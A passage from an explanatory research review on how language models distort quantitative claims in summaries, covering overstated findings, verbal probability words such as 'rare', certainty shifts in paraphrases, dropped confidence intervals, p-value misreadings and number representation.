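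On one set of 65 research questions, the overstated share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, about 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more in a sample. Besides lost quantifiers, they include other kinds of overstatement, such as combining several findings into a conclusion that no source reaches. But "scope expansion" was a recurring pattern. One report stated that image models of a certain type need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, when the evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons and showed the opposite in some settings.

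Some of this happened because the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, both relied on search snippets, which may leave out a study's limits. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The overstated share fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. These instructions helped, unlike the 2025 request for accuracy, perhaps because they were more specific about the problem.

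Models can also become too cautious. In a pilot test with 96 takeaways from 16 sets of papers, *CalBrief* (2026) found that an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence made conclusions systematically too weak. If 90% of patients responded, for example, "some patients responded" would be true, but most readers would picture far fewer.

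## Can models translate between numbers and words such as "rare" and "most"?

For everyday probabilities such as 25% or 75%, the best model in a 2026 test chose words that closely matched expert scales. Models have more trouble with small medical risks. Four chatbots tested in early 2025 took "rare" to mean about 4% on average, but on a European drug label it means at most 0.1%.

Summaries often replace figures with words because words are shorter and easier to read. If 1 in 2,000 patients in a trial had liver damage, a summary might call it "rare". A model may also have to turn a word into a figure, as when a patient asks how likely a "rare" side effect is. Either way, the size of the risk is conveyed accurately only if the writer and the reader take the word to mean roughly the same range of numbers.

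### Official scales and ordinary readers

Some institutions define words like these with numbers. The European Commission's scale for side effects sets an upper limit for most of its terms: 1 in 10 people for "common", 1 in 100 for "uncommon", 1 in 1,000 for "rare" and 1 in 10,000 for "very rare". Anything more frequent than 1 in 10 is "very common". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a chance of 0 to 33%.

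Most readers don't know these definitions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) pooled studies in which people put numbers on such words. On average, they put "rare" at 10%, a hundred times the European limit. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average when it was described as "common", and at 8.1% when they saw the number instead.

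People don't follow the European scale when they choose words either. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants described a risk of 1 in 200 as "common", while 29% chose "uncommon", the official word. The US intelligence scale seems closer to ordinary usage. *Verbal probabilities* reports almost perfect agreement on "roughly even chance", though less on "unlikely" and "likely".

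### What chatbots think "rare" means

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) is a study mainly from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In March 2025, the researchers put simulated patient questions about ten such words to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment the chatbots could answer freely, and in the other they had to give a single number.

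| Word | European range | Average of the four models | Average lay answer | Models' average ÷ European upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 42 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 12 |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% | 3.6 |

The 4.2% for "rare" is an average of the models' single answers, although Vanderbilt Health's news story reported it as an upper limit ("up to 4%"). The factors in the last column understate the gap because they compare an average with the top of a range. A typical value within the European range for "rare" would be about 0.03%, and the models' average is about 130 times that.

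The models also disagreed with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average for "common" was 16.5%, while Gemini 2.0's was 65.5%. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the number changed significantly when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe.

When the chatbots could answer freely, they often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Omissions were more common for anxious questions and severe conditions. Jackson and colleagues criticize the models for this because patients prefer numbers. But giving no number seems better than giving 4% for a side effect that a European label lists as "rare", and quoting the official range would be better than either.

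This test covered definitions, not summaries, so it doesn't show which word a model would choose for a risk of 1 in 2,000, or whether a model would keep the figure if the label said "rare (up to 1 in 1,000 people)". If the models use these words the way they interpret them, they might call a side effect that affects 4% of patients "rare", when the official word is "common". This probably wouldn't falsely reassure lay readers, because they take "rare" to mean a frequency even higher than 4%. It would be more worrying if a model read an official label and explained it to a patient using the lay meaning.

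### Choosing a word for a probability

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how models turn numbers into words. They gave each of nine models 100 probability estimates for events such as a flood or a patient having cancer, presented as the output of a forecasting system. For each estimate, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Seven of the models were open and mostly small, and the other two were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4.

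Consistency measured how often a model chose the same phrase when it saw the same input again. Calibration measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. The basic score compares every pair of inputs for which the model chose different phrases:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs with different phrases}}$$

Suppose a model calls 15% "unlikely", 55% "likely" and 75% "about as likely as not". It puts two of the three pairs in the right order but reverses the last two phrases, so its score is 0.67. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then lowered the scores of models that left some of the seven phrases unused.

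A model can be consistent without being calibrated. For example, a model that calls every risk "likely" is consistent, but it is wrong when the risk is 5%. Getting the same word from ten runs of the same summary therefore doesn't show that the word is right.

GPT-5.4 had perfect consistency and scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and DeepSeek-R1-7B scored only 0.18. GPT-5.4 is a big improvement on GPT-4. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 was better than chance but far from reliable at a similar task.

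The calibration score depends only on whether the phrases are in the right order, so a model that called 75% "unlikely" and 95% "likely" could still score well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' choices with expert scales, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and the weaker models' phrases were off by 24 to 41 points.

No model scored above 0.40 on describing how certain the prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Giving the models summary figures for each set of estimates didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with choosing the words, not with the statistics. But the design of the task may partly explain the low scores. The settings in the paper imply that even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the example prompt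 doesn't specify how much scatter counts as "highly uncertain", so always choosing "somewhat certain" would have been defensible. When the researchers scored the same answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

### From number to word and back

If one model writes a summary and another extracts figures from it, a number can be turned into words and then back into a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested this round trip with 19 models. They gave a model a whole number from 0 to 100, asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the phrase stood for.

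On average, GPT-5.5 was off from the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The worst model, Llama3-8B, was off by 27.7 points, more than the average error of 25 it would have had by always answering 50.

Some loss is unavoidable because a phrase covers a range of numbers. If a model divides the scale evenly among $k$ phrases, each phrase covers $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width:

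$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers in its answers, and the smallest possible error with 15 numbers is 1.7 points. More than half of its error therefore came from using phrases differently when turning numbers into words than when turning words into numbers.

An error of 4.5 points hardly matters when the true figure is 60%, but it could make a side effect with a risk of 0.05% seem about 90 times more likely than it is. A test that uses only whole percentages can't show how well models handle risks that small, so GPT-5.5's good result doesn't settle whether newer models would still misread "rare" on a drug label.

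The models also gave most of the words somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found a different problem in older models. Seven of the ten models they tested gave such words probabilities similar to those people gave, but the numbers depended on whether the statement was true. That would be a serious fault in a summary, because if a minister calls a recession "unlikely", a faithful restatement shouldn't depend on how probable a recession is according to the model.

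### Which percentage does "some" stand for?

Quantifiers raise the same problem for shares of a group. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2023) introduced QuRe, a dataset built from 744 Wikipedia sentences that contained percentages. Annotators replaced a percentage in each sentence with a quantifier, for example changing "4% Hispanic" to "few Hispanic" in a description of a neighbourhood's population. On average, "few" stood for about 7%, "some" for 23%, "most" for 69% and "all" for only 89%. The annotators often disagreed about which quantifier to use, so many percentages have no single right word.

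Li and colleagues also developed PRESQUE, a method for working back from the quantifier to the percentage. The simplest approach is to ask an entailment model how well "some apples are red" supports "30% of apples are red", and then repeat the question for every other percentage. But "some" is literally compatible with 90% too. PRESQUE therefore considers what a speaker would have said. Someone who knew that 90% of the apples were red would probably have said "most", so "some" suggests a lower figure. For a percentage $p$ and a quantifier $q$,

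$$P(p \mid q) \propto P(q \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here $P(q \mid p)$ is the chance that a speaker who knows the percentage chooses that quantifier, and $P(p)$ is how plausible the percentage was to begin with. PRESQUE estimates $P(q \mid p)$ by reversing the entailment question and scoring how well "30% of apples are red" supports "some apples are red".

Suppose the share of red apples can only be 30% or 90%, and both are equally plausible. A speaker says "some" 80% of the time if the share is 30%, but only 10% of the time if it is 90%. After hearing "some", a listener should give 30% a probability of

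$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1} \approx 89\%$$

For the sentence "Some kites are made of plastic", the simple approach gave a range of 80–100%, and PRESQUE gave 10–50%. Human judges favoured PRESQUE's range 62% of the time.

The overall gain was modest. The paper reports a relative improvement of 20%. The overlap between the predicted and correct ranges rose from 21.7 to 26.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best single guess fell in the correct range 25.1% of the time, up from 24.0%. These scores come from RoBERTa-large, which is tiny by today's standards, so they are weak evidence about current models.

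Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of squares and circles, and asked whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares. People typically used "most" when they judged that 91–100% were squares. The reasoning models o4-mini and GLM-4.6V typically used it at 51–70%. GPT-4o sometimes used it incorrectly, when it had itself judged that fewer than half of the objects were squares.

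The people in that study couldn't answer "nearly all", which may have led them to use "most" for higher percentages. Still, the result suggests that a model can correctly restate 55% as "most" and leave readers thinking of a much higher figure.

Models can also turn tables into statements with quantifiers. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026), four open models wrote statements such as "most people over 70 are retired" about small invented tables. Human annotators judged 56% of the sampled statements from Llama 3.1 8B to be true, and 96.5% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. However, the models could choose what to write about and so could avoid difficult comparisons, whereas a summarizer has to restate the source's findings, whatever they are.

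### When can a word replace the number?

A word restates a number faithfully if it has a definite meaning that the number satisfies. "Most" means more than half, so it is faithful to a source that gives 61.7%. "Nearly two-thirds" is usually better, because it is just as easy to read and tells the reader much more.

Words such as "rare", "common" and "likely" have no definite meaning without a scale. A summary can use them faithfully if the source does, or if it follows a scale that its readers know. Otherwise the number should stay, with the word beside it if that helps, as in "rare (about 1 in 2,000)". Schneider and colleagues report that people interpreted the IPCC's statements more accurately when the number appeared next to the word every time than when the definitions were in a separate table. Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* passes on similar advice to doctors: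 "Stop saying 'rare.' Say '2 in 100.'" (On the European scale, 2 in 100 is actually "common".)

People often misjudge the risk of a side effect even when they are given a number. In the studies reviewed in *Words or numbers?* (2014), only 9% to 50% of those who received a figure gave the correct probability afterwards. Verbal descriptions were less accurate, raising estimates by a further 10 percentage points for "rare" side effects and 35 points for "common" ones.

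A model should also keep the number when a word would hide an important difference. If 2% of patients have nausea on one drug and 8% on another, the European scale calls nausea "common" for both, although it is four times as frequent with the second. The model should also keep the number when a result is close to a threshold, since "most" covers both 51% and 95%.

Turning a word into a number is riskier, because the model has to add precision. It should give a number only if the source gives a scale or clearly follows one, and it should then state the whole range. On a European drug label, for example, "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, so a model shouldn't restate it as 4%, or even as a single figure within that range, such as 0.05%.

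## Do models keep the stated uncertainty?

Models often change the stated uncertainty, although most of the changes are slight. In a 2026 test of five mostly small models, between 12.5% and 75.3% of rewritten sentences sounded either more certain or less certain than the original, depending on the model and the task. Most of the models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. News-style rewriting changed the certainty most often, but only 4% to 16% of those rewrites changed it clearly.

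A source can express uncertainty in words, such as "may" or "suggests", or in statistics, such as a confidence interval or a p-value. There is much better evidence on whether models keep the words than on whether they keep the statistics.

### Measuring a change in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a sentence from a chest X-ray report that gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B, a small model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might treat a disease that the patient doesn't have.

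They call such changes certainty distortion. Let $c(x)$ be how certain a text $x$ sounds, from 0 to 1. For an original $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the change is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero. It is the sum of upward distortion ($\delta > 0$), as when "drug A may lower blood pressure" becomes "drug A lowers blood pressure", and downward distortion ($\delta < 0$). The measure ignores whether the claim is true and how confident the model itself is. (On that separate question, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that models' own hedges are an unreliable guide to their confidence.)

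The sources were 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each finding as a New York Times journalist would and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient.

Nobody can observe $c$ directly, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare each pair of texts without labeling the original. The five possible answers ranged from "clearly" the first text to "clearly" the second, with "no clear difference" in the middle. The model compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

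### How often certainty changed

The last two columns of the table show how many times a model raised the certainty for each time it lowered it.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
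| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both fields, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty more often than it lowered it only in radiology. Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it in that field.

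Some changes were small, but others turned a guess into a result. One paper concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "significantly reduced" it. Another source described when the happiness from having a child "may be strongest", and Gemini changed this to "is strongest".

Heavily hedged sentences have more room to become more certain than less certain, but this doesn't fully explain why models raise certainty more often than they lower it. The researchers ranked the originals by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

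Shortening explains some of the added certainty, because hedges take up words and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But for several models, about half of the news versions within one word of the original's length still sounded more certain. The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with, and found almost no relationship between agreement and strengthening.

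### What happens after five paraphrases?

Each model also paraphrased its own output for up to five rounds, and the judge compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first round, but in radiology the share of sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share whose certainty it had lowered stayed about the same.

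In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks harmless, and a check that compared each version only with the one before it might pass them all. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more hedges to lose, but the study doesn't show that this was the cause.

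This matters for research agents that pass notes from one model to another. But those agents usually condense their notes instead of just rewording them, so the rates from this test may not apply.

### News style, decoding and instructions

News style raised the distortion rate by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Gemini, compared with a plain paraphrase. Both models adopted verbs common in science journalism, such as "discovered". GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept phrases like "We find", and its distortion rate rose by 7 points.

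Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by raising certainty further. This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a temperature of 0, which has much the same effect as greedy decoding, greatly reduced broad conclusions. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right. But a low temperature isn't a dependable way to preserve uncertainty.

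The researchers also added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. The upward bias remained with the first two instructions and disappeared when the third was added. In paraphrases, upward shifts fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while downward shifts fell only from about 24% to 21%. Upward and downward shifts were then about equally common, but 40% of the sentences still shifted, and the balance doesn't help a reader who sees only one of them.

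### Larger models and longer texts

The researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger models. The downward rates in the table are the total minus the upward rate.

| Model | News style, up | News style, down | Radiology paraphrase, up | Radiology paraphrase, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

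In news style, total distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4's total of 46.1% was slightly above that of the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of news-style findings about twice as often as it raised it, so "language models exaggerate certainty" is too broad a summary of this study. In radiology, all three larger models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

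The five original models also paraphrased 500 whole abstracts and summarized each in one sentence. The stated certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In whole radiology findings, it changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. These rates are tentative because nobody has compared the judge's ratings with human ratings on whole documents.

### How far can the rates be trusted?

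People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 annotators compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts correlated more strongly with the average human verdict than a typical annotator's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for the average reader. But many individual readers wouldn't notice some of the changes it counts.

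The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty where there is none. In an early trial with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported a change in 13, of which 9 were upward. Some of these may have been real differences, since the researchers agreed poorly with each other on such pairs. Still, an error rate of 13% could explain most of GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5% for patient texts, though not the much higher rates for news style. The judge caught 91 of 100 deliberate increases in certainty and 99 of 100 deliberate decreases.

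The rates fall sharply if slight changes don't count. In news style, only 4.3% to 15.6% of rewrites differed "clearly" from the original, and four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

The results also depend on the judge. An older kind of model, which scores each text separately, detected changes in 29% to 42% of the news versions and 6% to 13% of the radiology paraphrases. The two judges also gave different results for Llama, with the older model scoring nearly all of Llama's changes in the radiology paraphrases as upward. Belem and colleagues had found this scorer poor at detecting increases in certainty, so its low totals don't refute theirs. The most secure result is that Claude, Gemini and Qwen tended to shift certainty upward, since this appeared with both judges.

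### Do people exaggerate less?

People often inflate scientific findings too. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories.

| Exaggeration, compared with the paper | Press releases | News stories |
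|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 36% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 39% |
| Stronger claim about humans from animal or other non-human research | 36% | 47% |

Each rate covers only the cases where that kind of exaggeration could arise. The 40%, for example, is 85 of 213 press releases, not 40% of all 462. The paper's abstract leaves this out, so a model that restated the abstract faithfully would probably mislead readers about the denominator.

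News stories mostly followed the press releases. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. A later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found exaggerated advice in 55% of news stories and stronger causal claims in 49%. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, press releases overstated causes less often after the 2014 study.

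These figures can't be compared directly with the models' rates. Sumner and colleagues rated causal claims on a scale that runs from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". A change from "might increase" to "increases" would count in both studies. But a change from "is associated with" to "might increase" strengthens the causal claim and adds a hedge, so the 2026 judge might well classify it as a fall in certainty. Also, the press release study counted only exaggeration, while the models' totals include changes in both directions.

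Running the same judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings gives a fairer comparison. It found changes in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the versions the models wrote when asked to imitate human-written news. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers had kept only findings whose news sentence readers had rated a close match, which probably excluded some of the worst human distortions. The journalists could also draw on more than one sentence of the paper.

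### What is lost without the interval?

A summary can keep every hedge and still lose the uncertainty if it leaves out the statistics. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks in 42.2% of patients given treatment A and 36.1% of those given the comparator. The difference is about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 16.4), so treatment A could plausibly be much better than the comparator or slightly worse.

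Now suppose a trial of 4,000 patients had found the same two percentages. The interval reaches about 10.2 points either side of its middle, and that distance shrinks with the square root of the number of patients:

$$\frac{10.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.2$$

The new interval would run from about 3 to 9 points, which would be good evidence that treatment A helps more patients. A summary that gives only "42.2% against 36.1%" is accurate for both trials, but the reader can't tell whether the evidence is suggestive or strong.

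Keeping the sample size would preserve most of this information, because a statistician could estimate the interval to within about a percentage point from the two percentages and the number of patients in each group. If a summary drops both the interval and the sample size, the reader can't do this.

### Do models keep intervals and sample sizes?

In 2023, models mostly dropped the stated uncertainty. Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, gave ChatGPT the full reports of 62 trials and asked for an abstract of each. They included the journal's word limit in the prompts and told the model to follow a standard checklist for trial abstracts. Assessors who didn't know who had written each abstract then checked it against the report.

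| Item reported adequately | Original abstracts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients randomised | 82% | 31% | 18% |
| Number analysed | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Size of the effect and its precision | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| Conclusion | 98% | 100% | 94% |

The models nearly always kept the conclusion but usually omitted or misstated the numbers that show how much to trust it. An item counted only if it was complete and accurate, so these rates combine omissions with errors. GPT-4 wrote four abstracts about unrelated studies, so it may not always have had access to the right report.

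Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts of 651 surgical trials from the full papers, under strict instructions not to make anything up. In the 250-word versions, the score for reporting the number of patients randomised rose from 37% to 61% of the maximum, the score for the number analysed from 22% to 46%, and the score for outcomes from 62% to 81%. These versions were also 43 words shorter than the originals on average, so lack of space doesn't force a model to drop these details.

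The two results are compatible. The surgical abstracts left much more room for improvement than those in Hwang's study, which came from top journals such as the *Lancet*. The surgical study also used a newer model and stricter instructions. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and in a check of 20 abstracts its scores agreed only moderately with those of two experts.

Sometimes the source text gives no confidence interval for the model to keep. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts* searched 31,665 abstracts from HIV and AIDS journals and found confidence intervals in 11% of those from 1988 and 56% of those from 2022. A model that summarizes only the abstract will often have to leave the interval out, even if the full paper gives one. It can still report the sample size if the abstract gives it.

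No published study seems to have tested whether models keep a survey's margin of error. The margin matters most when a result is near a threshold. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of 661 respondents gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points, so writing "most AI researchers" would overstate the evidence even if the respondents were a perfect random sample of the field.

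### Do models understand p-values?

A model can also keep a p-value and misread it. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, described a made-up experiment in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and the other 7.5 months. They varied only the p-value and asked models which statement best summarized the result. The first group lived longer on average whatever the p-value, so "no different" always misdescribes the data.

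In August and September 2024, researchers asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each version of the question 100 times. When the possible answers specified "only the subjects who took part", most models did well. Without those words, GPT-4o answered "no different" in 110 of 3,000 trials, GPT-4 Turbo in 588, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 770 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 1,566. These models treated weak evidence of a difference in general as proof of no difference in the study itself.

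Another question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on one drug and 44% on another, and asked which drug was more likely to help a new patient. Every ChatGPT version answered differently depending on whether the p-value was just below or just above 0.05. The evidence is almost the same at 0.049 and 0.051, so the answer shouldn't change. Reminding the models that conclusions shouldn't depend only on such a threshold didn't help, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, made the same mistake. Human researchers make it too, so models may have learned it from the papers they were trained on.

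*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which a research agent seemed to treat high p-values as a sign of strong significance, the reverse of what they mean. In one case, an agent compared how often humans and other primates lose teeth before death. None of its three comparisons was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08, 0.15 and 0.68), and one suggested that humans lose fewer teeth. The agent still scored the evidence that humans lose more teeth at 60 out of 100.

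### When the source overstates its own result

A source's wording sometimes doesn't match its statistics. The breast cancer abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, although its main result was not significant and the interval allowed for treatment A being worse. Researchers call such favourable wording "spin". Yun and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 or earlier on 30 abstracts with spin, all from cancer trials with non-significant main results, and on versions of the same abstracts rewritten to remove the spin.

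Spin raised human experts' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points out of 10, and every model's ratings by more. Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. Three models rated those summaries and scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, on average, when the original abstract had spin. Because these models were susceptible to spin, their scores don't show how much the summaries would mislead human patients.

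The rewritten abstracts aren't a perfect standard either. The one for the breast cancer trial states that treatment A "was not more effective", although the intervals did not rule out a real benefit. A summary that repeated either version's conclusion could misstate what the trial found. Both versions give the same statistics for the main result, so a summary of either could avoid this problem by giving the interval.

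## Why do models distort quantitative claims?

The best-supported explanation for misattributed numbers is that models lose the link between a value and its group, condition or statistic. The reason qualifiers disappear is less clear, because shortening, writing style and training could all remove them. The table shows a typical error that each proposed cause would produce in the invented blood-pressure trial, where blood pressure fell by at least 10 mmHg in 38.3% of the adults given drug A and 21.7% of those given a placebo.

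| Proposed cause | Typical error | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor representation of numbers | "38.8% of the adults given drug A responded." | Tested, but mainly on arithmetic and comparisons |
| Weak binding | "21.7% of the adults given drug A responded." | Tested on scientific papers and simple lists |
| Prior knowledge | "45% of the adults given drug A responded" (a figure remembered from another trial) | Tested with documents that contradict what models know |
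| Compression and style | "Drug A lowers blood pressure." | Style tested, length only partly |
| Training incentives | "Drug A is highly effective." | Mostly conjecture |

### Do models know how large a number is?

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. So 38.3 would become "3", "8", ".", "3" in one model and "38", ".", "3" in another. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. If the vectors represented a number's size poorly, the model might write a different number in the summary.

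*Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) tested this idea on eight summarization models, all tiny by today's standards. White trained a small network, called a probe, to recover a quantity from each model's vectors. The six tasks covered percentages, basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), amounts such as "15.3 billion", ranges, sums and units. For percentages below 100, the probe made larger errors on four of the eight models' vectors than on random vectors.

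White argued that poor representation is an important source of invented figures, but didn't check whether the models that did badly on the probes also wrote more wrong numbers. A model can also do badly on a probe when it has the information in a form that the probe can't read.

That seems to have misled several earlier studies. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) noticed that the vectors for numbers follow wave-like patterns. A wave that repeats every ten numbers would separate 38 from 39 but not from 48, so a model needs waves of several lengths. With a probe designed for these waves, they recovered the whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. The probe did worse on OLMo 2 32B, although that model still got more than 99% of additions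 and subtractions right.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this to ordinary sentences about medicine, cooking and other subjects. In most layers of six models, its probe read the number correctly over 90% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, meaning a billion or more written out in full. That could matter for company accounts but hardly matters for percentages.

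*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still calls tokenization the main structural obstacle to representing numbers, and attributes the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to it. The choice of tokens can affect what a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on adding six-digit numbers, a model with three-digit tokens learned the wave patterns, while one with a token for almost every whole number learned none.

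A model can also represent a number well but fail to use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a probe could read the correct answer from their vectors over 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. When both numbers used the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

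Restating a figure mostly means copying its tokens, which doesn't require knowing how large it is. Poor representation of numbers' size should therefore matter most when a model has to round, convert or compare them. It is a weak explanation for why a model would copy a figure exactly but attach it to the wrong experiment.

### Keeping a value attached to the right thing

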